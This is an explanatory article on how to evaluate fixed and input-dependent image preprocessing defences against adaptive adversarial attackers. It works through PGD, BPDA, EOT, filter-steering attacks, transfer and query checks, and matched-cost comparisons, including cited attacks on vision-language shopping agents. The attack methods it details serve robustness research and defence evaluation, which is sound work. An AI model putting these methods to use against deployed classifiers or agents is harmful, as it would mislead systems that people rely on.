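# Input-dependent and fixed preprocessing defences against adaptive attackers

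## What fixed and input-dependent preprocessing are, and what the attacker knows

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most classifiers in use are neural networks. A small, deliberate change to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make such a network return the wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) dates the term to about 2014, though researchers had fooled linear spam filters by editing emails ten years earlier.

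A preprocessing defence alters a picture before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove the attacker's change. Fixed preprocessing does the same thing to every picture, such as blurring it or compressing it at one setting. In input-dependent preprocessing, the picture's content determines what happens to it. Examples are a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and a denoiser built on a diffusion model (a neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step).

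### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Let x be the original picture, written as a list of numbers with one entry per pixel and colour channel, and let δ be the attacker's change, so that the classifier receives x + δ. The change must leave the true label intact, and only a human can judge whether it does. Human perception is hard to model, as *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) notes, so researchers put a numerical limit on δ instead. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and three versions are common.

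An ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any single coordinate. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value in a photograph by up to eight levels, which leaves a faint grain over the whole image. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Changing one value by ten levels gives δ a length of ten, as does changing a hundred values by one level each. An ℓ0 budget limits the number of coordinates that change, regardless of how much each one changes. With an ℓ0 budget of twenty pixels, an attacker may turn twenty pixels of a road sign pure white but cannot change any others.

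Results under one budget do not carry over to another. CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour pictures, has 3,072 coordinates per picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes every coordinate by the full 8/255 produces a δ with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives almost the same length, 1.73. Both are far above the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) uses in one of its tests.

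Real attackers need not respect any of these limits. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such limits match real threats poorly. They still use them because a precise limit makes a claim of robustness testable, and because a system that fails within the limits will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker too.

### One rule for every input, or a rule the input selects

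The defended system is f(g(x)), where f is the base classifier and g is the preprocessing. An attack succeeds when some δ within the budget makes f(g(x + δ)) return a wrong label. The budget applies before preprocessing and does not limit the distance between g(x + δ) and g(x).

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) wanted g to remove the perturbation but keep enough of the picture for f to classify. These goals conflict, so in practice g changes the picture only slightly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the typical case as g(x) ≈ x. The defence's clean accuracy loss is the accuracy it loses on unattacked pictures.

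The simplest preprocessing is linear, g(x) = Ax, with one matrix A for all pictures. Box and Gaussian blurs have this form, and each row of A holds the weights with which one output pixel averages its neighbours. So does projection by principal component analysis (PCA), apart from a constant shift. The defender finds the directions in which a set of clean pictures varies most, and then strips from every new picture whatever lies outside them. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) proposed this projection as a defence and found that it helped one convolutional network only marginally, probably because it discards local detail that such networks rely on. For any linear g the surviving perturbation is

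g(x + δ) − g(x) = Aδ,

which is the same whichever picture the attacker started from.

Many input-dependent filters have the form g(x) = A(x)x. Milanfar and Delbracio (2024), in *Denoising*, break the operation into two steps: a nonlinear step computes the weights from the picture, and a linear step uses them to average its pixels. In non-local means, a classical denoiser, the weight between pixels i and j starts from

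K_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2α²),

where x_i is the small patch around pixel i and α sets the strength. The filter then divides each row by its sum, so that the weights for one output pixel add up to 1. Similar patches average with each other, wherever in the picture they lie, and dissimilar ones barely mix. As Gavaskar, Athalye and Chaudhury (2021), in *On Plug-and-Play Regularization using Linear Denoisers*, observe, such a filter is no longer linear, because the matrix changes with x. *The Little Engine that Could* (2016) lists the bilateral filter, which weighs pixels by closeness in both position and brightness, under the same form. A median filter fits as well. Each row of its A(x) contains a single 1, and the ranking of the neighbouring values decides where that 1 stands.

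Suppose two neighbouring pixels on either side of an edge have the values 100 and 124. A blur that weights them equally turns both into 112, and the edge disappears. A filter that compares single pixel values by the formula above, with α = 10, computes each new value by giving the pixel itself a weight of 1 and its neighbour a weight of 0.056. It returns about 101 and 123, so the edge survives.

Almost any function can be written as A(x)x with a suitable choice of matrix, so the formula alone cannot separate fixed from input-dependent preprocessing. The distinction depends on whether the picture's content selects the operation, and some transformations are borderline. Bit-depth reduction to 3 bits rounds every value to the nearest of eight levels, about 36 apart. Depending on the picture, changing a value by 8 may have no effect after rounding, or may push the value over a threshold and become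 a jump of 36. JPEG compression has the same effect, but it rounds the frequency coefficients of blocks of pixels. Neither transformation is linear, but both count as fixed because they apply one rounding rule to every picture. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies them the same way.

Preprocessing can be random and still be either fixed or input-dependent. Random resizing, random cropping and added noise are fixed, because they draw their operation from a distribution that ignores the picture's content. The total variation defence of Guo and colleagues randomly discards half of the pixels, then searches for the smoothest picture consistent with the rest. It is input-dependent because that search depends on the content. Their image quilting is also input-dependent, since it replaces each patch with a close match from a database of a million clean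 ones. A diffusion purifier that adds the same amount of noise to every picture is still input-dependent, because the denoising that follows depends on the content.

The distinction between fixed and input-dependent preprocessing is a convention about how a defence is built, since any deterministic preprocessor g, however elaborate, still makes f(g(x)) a single fixed function of x. Croce and colleagues instead contrast "static" defences with "adaptive" ones that run an iterative optimisation at test time. Their adaptive class excludes the median filter and includes methods that alter the classifier itself. To avoid confusion, it is best to use "adaptive" only for attackers.

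### What the attacker knows

Guo and colleagues ran their main tests against a grey-box attacker, who knows the architecture and weights of the base classifier but does not know that its inputs are preprocessed. This attacker optimises δ against f alone. Lin and colleagues used the same attacker in their main tests of AI agents that shop on web pages, reasoning that anyone who supplies a product photo can attack the open model behind the agent.

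An adaptive attacker knows both f and g and optimises against f(g(x + δ)). Where g has no usable gradient, the attacker uses the gradient of a simpler function instead (BPDA), and where g is random, the attacker averages gradients over many draws (EOT). The attacker knows the distribution of the random draws but not their outcomes at test time. Carlini and colleagues justify these assumptions by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure when everything about it except a small secret is known. They require the secret to be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh noise for each input meets these requirements, but a single random vector that the defender adds to every output does not, since an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

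The query attacker sees neither f nor g and can only submit pictures and read the answers, which are sometimes just labels. Because those answers come from the whole defended system, the attacker's search accounts for the preprocessing even though the attacker knows nothing about it. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version in which the attacker tries up to 30 random patterns per picture and learns from each only whether a small local model answered or passed the picture on to a larger one in the cloud.

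The same work shows how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. Gu and colleagues attacked a system in which a small model forwards pictures it is not confident about, and the attacker wants it to forward everything. The model forwards 46.3% of clean pictures and 99.9% of attacked ones. They put twelve preprocessing settings in front of it, ten fixed (JPEG, bit-depth reduction, noise, random resizing with padding) and two that use a 3×3 median filter. Against an attacker unaware of the preprocessing, the best setting, JPEG at quality 50, cut forwarding to 85.6%. When the attacker took the preprocessing into account, the model forwarded at least 99.8% of attacked pictures under all twelve settings.

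That is weak evidence for ranking the median filter against JPEG. The target was a confidence threshold rather than a label, and the attacker had a budget of 8/255 when 0.5/255 was enough against the unprotected system, so the test could not have revealed a modest difference between settings. The result is good evidence that protection against an unaware attacker may not predict protection against an informed one. An informed attacker need not remove all the protection, though. In an earlier evaluation that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG at quality 75 lowered the success rate of attacks on a vision-language model from 93.3% to 21.6%, and optimising through the JPEG step raised it only to 53.3%.

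Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and regard success against them as the bare minimum. This is somewhat harsh for deployed systems, since real attackers often don't know about the defence or don't make the effort to get around it. But the defender cannot count on this continuing, and a comparison that holds only until attackers learn how the defences work is of little use to someone choosing between them.

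### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a system is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Evaluators cannot try every perturbation, so they run an attack and measure the share of pictures that the system still labels correctly. The attack is usually some form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each one. Because the attack may miss a perturbation that works, the measured share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

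Suppose that a fixed blur keeps 50% accuracy under some attack and an input-dependent denoiser keeps 60% under the same attack. The denoiser may be more robust, or it may only be harder to attack, and a better attack would lower its accuracy to 40%. The second possibility matters because input-dependent defences tend to be harder to attack. Croce and colleagues list several difficulties that arise when a defence optimises at test time: gradients that vanish, explode or do not exist, randomness that forces the attacker to average over many runs, and running times up to hundreds of times those of the plain classifier. Each of these weakens an attack with a given compute budget, so a standard attack will tend to overstate the robustness of the input-dependent defence.

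### Why input-dependence might help, and why it might not

A fixed blur applies the same strength to every part of every image. If it is strong enough to remove the perturbation, it will often blur the edges too. An input-dependent filter can smooth flat areas heavily and edges lightly, or remove a single outlier pixel without changing its neighbours. In principle, it removes more of the perturbation for the same loss of accuracy on clean images.

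The argument can also be made geometrically. Natural images fill only a thin, curved region of the space of possible pixel values, and noise pushes a picture off that region. Milanfar and Delbracio describe denoising as an approximate projection back onto it. When the noise is small, the projection is onto the flat surface that touches the region near the clean picture. PCA instead projects every picture onto the same flat surface. If adversarial perturbations also point away from natural images, the denoiser should remove them with less damage to the picture than PCA.

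But the theory of denoising assumes noise that is random and knows nothing of the picture, and an attacker chooses δ with the picture and the filter in view. The attacker also supplies the very input from which the filter computes its weights. For g(x) = A(x)x, the surviving perturbation has two parts:

g(x + δ) − g(x) = A(x + δ)δ + [A(x + δ) − A(x)]x.

The first part corresponds to the Aδ of a linear filter. The second part, which has no counterpart in a linear filter, is the damage the attacker does by changing the weights. Those weights act on all of x, which is much larger than δ.

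Suppose the attacker can change each of the two pixels in the earlier example by up to eight levels, and moves 100 up to 108 and 124 down to 116. The pixels are now similar enough that their relative weight rises from 0.056 to 0.73, and the filter returns about 111 and 113. The edge it was supposed to protect is gone, and each output has moved by ten levels, more than the attacker was allowed to change the input. A fixed weighted average cannot do this, because the average of changes of at most eight levels is also at most eight. If the filter had kept its weights from the clean picture, each output would have moved by about seven levels.

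The two-pixel example proves nothing about a trained network behind a modern denoiser, and a larger change in pixel values need not change the label. But the concern extends beyond toy filters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared attacked images before and after they passed through DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier. DiffPure visibly altered the images, but the adversarial effect remained.

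The filter uses the input's content to decide where to act, so an attacker can misdirect it by changing that content. Whether this helps the defence more than the attacker may depend on whether the attacker can change a few pixels or make small changes everywhere. The question is whether choosing the operation based on the input makes the classifier more robust than applying one rule to every input, when the attacker knows the defence and both approaches lose the same accuracy on clean inputs.

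## Building an attack that accounts for the preprocessing

An adaptive attack starts from PGD on the undefended classifier. The attacker then adds a workaround for each difficulty the preprocessing creates, whether that is a missing gradient, randomness or a long chain of steps.

### PGD on the base classifier

The loss L measures how badly the classifier does on the true label y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that f assigns to y. Starting from a random point within the budget, PGD repeats the update

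x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(f(x_t), y)) ).

Each entry of the gradient ∇L is the rate at which the loss rises as one coordinate increases. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker uses only the signs of these entries and moves every coordinate by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 120 and always has a positive gradient reaches 128 after four steps and stays there. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead scales the whole gradient to length α and shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds the budget.

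The loss surface of a neural network has many local peaks, so PGD could get stuck on a poor one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The runs ended at many different peaks, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much better peaks. Their evidence comes from classifiers without preprocessing, though, and rounding or ranking pixel values changes the loss surface.

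Running PGD against the classifier f alone, without the preprocessing, is the grey-box attack. It is still worth running first because it takes little compute and the adversarial images it produces can be used later as a check.

### Differentiating through the preprocessing

If g has a gradient, the attacker applies the chain rule:

∇L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ v, where v = ∇L(f(u), y) at u = g(x).

J_g is the Jacobian of g, which records how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. Standard software computes the product J_gᵀv automatically. For a blur with matrix A, the gradient is Aᵀv, so the gradient at each input pixel is a weighted sum of the gradients at the output pixels it contributes to. For a PCA projection, the gradient contains only directions that the projection keeps. Athalye and colleagues note that when g is smooth, the ordinary gradient is often enough to defeat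 the defence.

A median filter also has a usable gradient, even though it works by ranking. Each output equals one of the input pixels, so its derivative is 1 for that pixel and 0 for the rest. For example, a filter with a window of three turns the middle three pixels of the row 10, 12, 50, 14, 16 into 12, 14 and 16, which removes the outlier, 50. If the classifier's gradients at those outputs are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, the filter passes them back to the input pixels with values 12, 14 and 16, respectively. The outlier's gradient is zero, which is correct for an attacker who can change each pixel by at most eight levels, because the outlier would stay between 42 and 58 and still be the largest value in every window.

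This gradient is valid only until the ranking changes. If the attacker raises the 14 by more than two levels, it overtakes the 16 and also becomes the median of a second window. PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so it accounts for such changes. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked median filters this way by treating the filter as part of the model and running a gradient-based optimiser on the whole. They fooled the classifier on every picture they tried, with changes about as small as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

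### BPDA: replacing a gradient that is missing

Rounding is harder, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. JPEG compression has the same problem. Backward pass differentiable approximation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real preprocessing forwards and replaces only its derivative, using a smoother function h that behaves similarly. One step goes as follows:

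1. Compute u = g(x_t) with the real preprocessing.
2. Compute v, the gradient of the loss L(f(u), y) at u.
3. Compute d = J_h(x_t)ᵀ v. If h is the identity, d is simply v.
4. Set x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(d) ).

Suppose g rounds to 3 bits, so that its levels include 36, 73, 109 and 146. The loss depends on two pixels after rounding, L = 0.02u₁ − 0.01u₂, and the label is wrong once L exceeds 2. The original pixels are 120 and 60, which round to 109 and 73 and give L = 1.45. The true gradient is zero because a tiny change to either pixel does not affect the rounded values. With the identity as h, the attacker uses (0.02, −0.01) instead. A step with α = 4 moves the pixels to 124 and 56, which still round to 109 and 73, so the loss does not change. The next step moves them to 128 and 52, which round to 146 and 36. The loss rises to 2.56 and the label is now wrong, after a total change of 8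 to each pixel.

BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each step is inexact. Athalye and colleagues also found that the forward pass has to use the real g. When they used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

The identity is only the simplest choice of h. For thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel into a string of on/off values, Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard steps with ramps. On CIFAR-10, the specialised attack used by the defence's designers left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), while the BPDA attack reduced it to 0%. An attacker can also train a neural network to imitate g and differentiate through the network, as *Keep It Real* (2025) describes.

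It also helps to substitute gradients for as few preprocessing stages as possible. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence that drops random pixels and then reconstructs the image by matrix estimation. Its designers had attacked it by treating both stages as the identity. But dropping pixels has an exact gradient, which is zero for every dropped pixel, so only the reconstruction needs a substitute.

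He et al. attacked bit-depth reduction without any substitute gradient. They ran the optimiser on the undefended classifier, rounded the picture after every step, and checked whether the rounded version fooled the classifier. Repeating this from many random starts fooled it on every CIFAR-10 picture they tried at 3 bits, although the changes were on average over four times as large as without rounding. This increase may overstate the protection, because the attack never optimised the rounded picture directly.

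### When the identity is a good substitute

With the identity as h, a small step moves x along v, and the loss changes to first order at the rate vᵀJ_g v. The attack makes progress if this rate is positive. For a PCA projection P, the rate is the squared length of Pv, which is never negative, but the attacker wastes part of the budget on directions that P removes. For a three-pixel average, the rate can be negative. Averaging turns an alternating pattern of +1, −1, +1, −1 into −1/3, +1/3, −1/3, +1/3, so a step along that pattern would lower the loss. For the median filter in the five-pixel row above, the identity would assign a gradient of +0.5 to the pixel with value 14, when the true gradient is −0.2. Since blurs and medians have real gradients, an attacker has little reason to use the identity for them.

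The usual justification for the identity is that g(x) ≈ x, but similar values do not guarantee similar slopes. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and the identity still works because the output rises with the input over larger changes. An ideal purifier, by contrast, would return the same clean picture for every slightly perturbed version, so g(x) would be almost exactly x, yet a small change to x would not change the output.

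The July 2026 study *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* examined how far real purifiers are from the identity. Its response maps for clean pictures show that a mean filter, a Gaussian filter and JPEG mostly preserve the picture's structure, while diffusion purifiers make stronger, structured changes. The study concludes that the identity approximation suits the first three but fails for diffusion. It does not explain how the maps were computed and gives no distances for them, so the comparison is visual. It did not include a median filter.

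A second set of maps in the study measures something closer to slope. For each purifier, the researchers first averaged ten runs on a clean picture. They then added random noise of +16/255 or −16/255 to every coordinate, averaged ten more runs, and recorded how each output value had moved. They repeated this with five noise patterns and sorted the locations into three groups:

- The output never moved by more than 2/255.
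- The output always moved by more than that and in the same direction, even though the noise at that location had changed sign.
- Everything else, which the study treats as still open to attack.

Stronger purifiers had more locations in the first two groups. This is evidence against the identity approximation, in which each output value rises and falls with its own input value. But the noise was random, and a purifier may remove random noise but not an attacker's perturbation.

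The study tests this more directly by comparing two attacks run through the same small diffusion model, one using the identity in the backward pass and the other using the model's true gradient. The resulting pictures were then tried on other purifiers under a budget of 4/255. Against DiffPure, the identity version succeeded on 15.8% of pictures and the true gradient on 63.6%. This is good evidence that the identity is a poor substitute for the gradient of a diffusion model. The experiment cannot show that the identity works for JPEG, because neither attack ran through JPEG. The identity attack also didn't always do worse against diffusion purifiers than against JPEG. Its pictures fooled the classifier 64.0% of the time behind SSNI, a diffusion purifier, and 54.2% of the time behind JPEG.

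The better evidence for the simpler filters comes from older work by Athalye and colleagues, who circumvented JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction by treating the preprocessing as the identity when computing gradients. The same approximation worked against total variation minimisation and image quilting, which are both input-dependent. It also cut accuracy to 9% for PixelDefend, which replaces a picture with a more probable one nearby. PixelDefend searches only within a small distance of its input, so its output stays close to the original picture. Input-dependence alone therefore doesn't make the identity approximation fail.

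### EOT: averaging over random preprocessing

When g is random, the gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation maximises the average loss over the defence's random draws instead. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling:

1. Draw K random versions of the preprocessing, g₁ to g_K.
2. For each one, compute the gradient d_k of L(f(g_k(x_t)), y), using BPDA where necessary.
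3. Average them: d = (d₁ + … + d_K) / K.
4. Take a PGD step along sign(d), then draw again for the next step.

Suppose four draws give the gradients (0.3, −0.1), (−0.2, −0.2), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.2) for two pixels with values 120 and 60. The average is (0.15, −0.10), so a step with α = 2 moves the pixels to 122 and 58. An attacker using only the second draw would have lowered both pixels, and one using only the third would have raised both.

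An attack on random preprocessing is stronger when it samples new transformations at every step. One defence randomly resizes and pads each picture. Its designers tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and considered attacking a much larger set computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfit to the fixed set. When they sampled new patterns at every step, accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs.

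If K is too small, a randomised defence looks stronger than it is. *DRIFT* (2025) raised K from 5 to 20 against one such defence, and robust accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 8/255. Raising K from 10 to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points at the larger budget, so even 20 samples may not be enough there. In the July 2026 study, raising K from 1 to 5 increased the success rate against DiffPure from 49.0% to 63.6%, and K = 10 brought it to 67.4%. The time per image rose from 2.3 minutes at K = 5 to 21.4 minutes at K = 10, because ten runs no longer fitted in memory together.

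Some defenders run the preprocessing several times and average the classifier's outputs before choosing a label. The attacker should then average in the same place. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives the combined BPDA and EOT gradient for this case:

d = (1/K) Σ_k ∇_{u_k} L( (1/K) Σ_j f(u_j), y ),

where u₁ to u_K are the outputs of independent runs. The loss applies to the averaged prediction, which is what the defender uses.

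An evaluator can also remove the randomness. *PurSAMERE* (2026) includes an attack in which the defender and attacker use the same random seed, which makes the defence deterministic and EOT unnecessary. This attacker knows more than one who knows only the distribution of the draws, but the test is still a useful diagnostic because any robustness that disappears when the seed is known came from the randomness rather than from removing the perturbation.

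### Preprocessing that runs many steps

Some preprocessors refine the image over dozens or hundreds of steps. The attacker can unroll such a loop into one very deep network and apply the chain rule through it, which multiplies the Jacobians of all the steps together. Over twenty steps, a gradient that shrinks by a fifth at each step ends at about 1% of its original size, and one that grows by a fifth at each step ends at about 38 times its original size.

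Memory is the other obstacle, since ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every step. With checkpointing, the attacker can instead save the picture at every tenth step of a 100-step loop, then recompute ten steps at a time on the backward pass. This cuts memory use to roughly a tenth and gives exactly the same gradient, but requires about one extra forward pass. Checkpointing does not fix a gradient that vanishes or explodes.

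An attacker can save compute by building the attack against a shortened copy of the defence and testing the result on the full version. Croce and colleagues did this with a defence that runs 20 optimisation steps on each input, building their perturbations against a 5-step copy. The July 2026 study did the same for diffusion. Its attack succeeded against DiffPure 57.6% of the time with one denoising step in the copy, 63.6% with three and 64.0% with five. Going from three steps to five raised the time per picture from 2.3 to 10.4 minutes. A short copy captures much of what the attacker needs, but the success rate may have levelled off because of the limits of this copy rather than those of the defence.

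Against a purifier that moves the input in small steps, Croce and colleagues also averaged the classifier's gradient over the images from every step, which pushes each image towards a wrong label. An identity backward pass uses only the gradient at the final image.

Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variables for attacking preprocessors that project onto a set of natural-looking pictures. The attacker writes x = h(z), where h only produces pictures that the projection leaves unchanged, and searches over z, so there is no need to differentiate through the projection's loop. They tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one that a generative network can produce, and found adversarial digits that a perfect projection would have left unchanged. The real projection was imperfect and altered these digits, which protected the defence better than a perfect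 projection would have. They therefore went back to BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of digits.

### Steering the part that inspects the input

All of these methods apply to fixed and input-dependent preprocessing alike. Input-dependent preprocessing gives the attacker one more option. Write it as g(x) = T_{s(x)}(x), where s inspects the picture and returns a setting, and T applies the operation with that setting. The setting might be a mask of pixels to clean more heavily, an estimate of how strong the perturbation is, or a choice among several filters. The attacker can look for a perturbation that also changes the setting. The objective, over all δ within the budget, is to maximise

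L( f(T_{s(x+δ)}(x+δ)), y ) + λ · R( s(x+δ) ).

The first term is the usual loss for the whole system. R scores how well the setting suits the attacker, and λ is the weight on that score. If the setting is a strength estimate, R could be −s, which favours weaker cleaning. If it is a mask, R could be minus the share of the perturbation inside the mask. With a fixed transformation, s is constant, so the second term has no effect.

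The first term alone is enough if s has a good gradient and the attacker differentiates through s too. The two-pixel filter described earlier shows why the second condition matters. It averages values of 100 and 124 with a weight that depends on how similar they are. Lowering the 124 by one level makes the pixels more alike and increases the weight, so the first output rises by about 0.25. An attacker who treats the weight as a constant would expect the output to fall by 0.05 and would push the second pixel in the wrong direction.

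The extra term is useful when s has no gradient, as with a threshold or a hard choice between filters. For a choice among K filters, the attacker can run K attacks, each through one filter, using R to move s towards that filter. If s is easy to move, the attacker can choose the weakest filter for each picture. Otherwise, the attacker uses part of the budget to move s and has less left for fooling the classifier.

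This trade-off makes λ hard to set. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) tested its own defence with an attack that added an entropy loss to the classification loss. The attack improved as the weight of the entropy loss rose and then got worse, which the paper presents as a sign that the defence is hard to exploit. That reading seems too generous, because almost any weighted sum behaves this way once the second term outweighs the first, and an attacker can try several weights on each picture and keep whichever works. Adding a second term does not always help, either. One purifier relies on a discriminator, a network trained to recognise attacked pictures. Its designers included the discriminator's output in their attack's objective, but the attack did no better than one on the undefended classifier. Croce and colleagues did better using the classification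 loss alone, with the real purifier in the forward pass.

Evaluations often run the part of a defence that inspects the input but don't try to influence its decision. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a defence in which a gate determines how a recording is purified. The paper's attack runs the gate at every step but uses the identity for the backward pass, so the attacker has no gradient for changing the gate's decision. The BPDA test in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) has the same limitation. The paper's defence, SSNI, estimates a separate noise level for each picture, but the test treats the whole purifier as the identity in the backward pass.

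### Transfer and query attacks as checks

An attack built from approximations can fail because the approximations are bad, so it helps to check it against attacks that need no gradient from the defence. The simplest runs PGD on the base classifier and submits the resulting pictures to the defended system. Croce and colleagues warn that using AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, to produce these pictures can make the defence look stronger than it is, because AutoAttack returns the original picture whenever it fails to fool the classifier it is attacking. If that classifier is already fairly robust, most of the transferred pictures are clean. In one of their tests, the defended system kept 60.9% accuracy against AutoAttack's output, but only 52.2% against pictures chosen for their high loss, whether or not they had fooled the original classifier.

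Pictures made against another preprocessor can be more effective, depending on the preprocessor. In the July 2026 study, attacks built through a mean filter fooled the classifier behind DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, while attacks built through the small diffusion model worked against the mean filter 94.2% of the time. A perturbation that survives a strong purifier often survives a weak one, but the reverse is rare.

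Query attacks use only the system's outputs, so they don't depend on a gradient that the preprocessing could hide. Croce and colleagues recommend Square, which makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that worsen the classifier's scores, and RayS, which uses only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per picture, RayS cut the accuracy of one defence from a reported 79.2% to 66.6%, exactly what the classifier achieved without the defence. Query attacks are usually weaker than good gradient attacks, so when a query attack does better, the gradient attack is probably faulty.

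The evaluator should then count a picture as robust only if it survives every attack, as Athalye and colleagues advise. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on pictures 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on pictures 21 to 60. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but the system withstands both on only 40 pictures.

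## Setting up a fair comparison with a fixed transformation

For a fair comparison, both defences must use the same base classifier, face equally strong attacks with the same perturbation budget, and lose the same amount of accuracy on clean images. Otherwise, an input-dependent defence can do better for reasons unrelated to its use of the input.

### Classifier, attack effort and computation

Both systems should use the same base classifier with the same weights, and the results should include its robust accuracy without preprocessing. One defence that Croce and colleagues tested kept 61.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 63.0% for the classifier alone. If the designers of the input-dependent defence retrained the classifier on preprocessed images, the fixed transformation should get a retrained classifier too.

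Attack effort is harder to equalise than the budget, because the same number of steps can be enough against a blur but far too few against a diffusion purifier. It is better to run each attack until more steps stop helping. Lin and colleagues attacked two diffusion purifiers on 20 web pages. After 60 steps, their shopping agent's accuracy was 97.5% with one purifier and 95.0% with the other. After 180 steps and a restart, it was 95.0% and 80.0%, so stopping at 60 steps would have hidden most of the difference between the purifiers.

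It is often impossible to give both defences equal computation, since no JPEG setting takes as long as a diffusion model. But a defender with that much computing time could also use it to run a larger classifier or to average predictions over many noisy copies of the picture, so the comparison should include these alternatives. At a minimum, the results should include the time per picture. Croce and colleagues point out that a slow defence could even help the defender if it adds even more computation for the attacker.

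### Matched clean cost

Stronger preprocessing usually removes more of the perturbation but loses more accuracy on clean images, so a defence can look better than a fixed transformation only because the transformation was set too weak. To prevent this, the evaluator tries many settings of the fixed transformation, keeps those that lose no more clean accuracy than the defence under test, and compares the defence with the most robust of them. The settings include no preprocessing, which loses no clean accuracy.

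Lin and colleagues measured the following figures for their shopping agent, against an attacker unaware of the preprocessing:

| Fixed setting | Clean cost (points) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise, 8/255 | 2.5 | 30.0% |
| Added noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% |
| Added noise, 24/255 | 4.0 | 48.3% |
| Added noise, 32/255 | 6.5 | 48.3% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 3.5 | 26.7% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 4.0 | 30.0% |
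| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 5.0 | 38.3% |

Suppose an input-dependent defence lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points and keeps 45% accuracy under the same attack. Four of the eight fixed settings lower clean accuracy by no more than that. The best of them, JPEG at quality 60, keeps 40.0% under attack, so the defence is 5 points more accurate. If the defence lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points, noise of strength 24/255 would also qualify, and the defence would be 3.3 points less accurate than the best fixed setting.

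Small errors in measuring the loss of clean accuracy therefore matter. The losses in the table come from 200 pages, and the 95% interval for noise of strength 24/255 runs from 0.5 to 8.0 points. It is safer to plot robust accuracy against the loss of clean accuracy over a range of settings for both defences, and to claim an advantage only if it holds when the match shifts slightly.

Lin and colleagues use a slightly different rule. For each type of transformation, they pick the setting that loses the most clean accuracy without losing more than the defence does. This assumes that settings that lose more clean accuracy are more robust, which is not always true of JPEG. With a limit of 3.5 points, their rule would pick quality 90 over quality 60, even though quality 60 loses less clean accuracy and keeps 13 points more accuracy under attack. The ranking may also change once the attacker knows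 the preprocessing, so the evaluator should choose the fixed setting by its accuracy under an adaptive attack.

### Replacing the estimate with a constant

Suppose a purifier estimates a noise level for each picture and is more robust than JPEG at the same loss of clean accuracy. The improvement may come entirely from its diffusion model rather than from the noise estimate, which an ablation can test. In the earlier notation, the defence is T_{s(x)}(x), where s(x) is the setting computed from the picture. The evaluator replaces s(x) with a constant c, chosen so that T_c has the same loss of clean accuracy as the original, and runs an adaptive attack on each version. The attack on the original should also try to change s(x). If the original is no more robust than T_c, estimating the setting from the input did not help.

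Setting c to the estimator's average choice is a weaker test than matching the estimator's clean accuracy, because the average constant can reduce clean accuracy less than the estimator does. Lin and colleagues compared one noise-level estimator with both constants. The estimator did better than the average level but worse than the level with the same clean accuracy. They ran this comparison only against an attacker unaware of the purifier.

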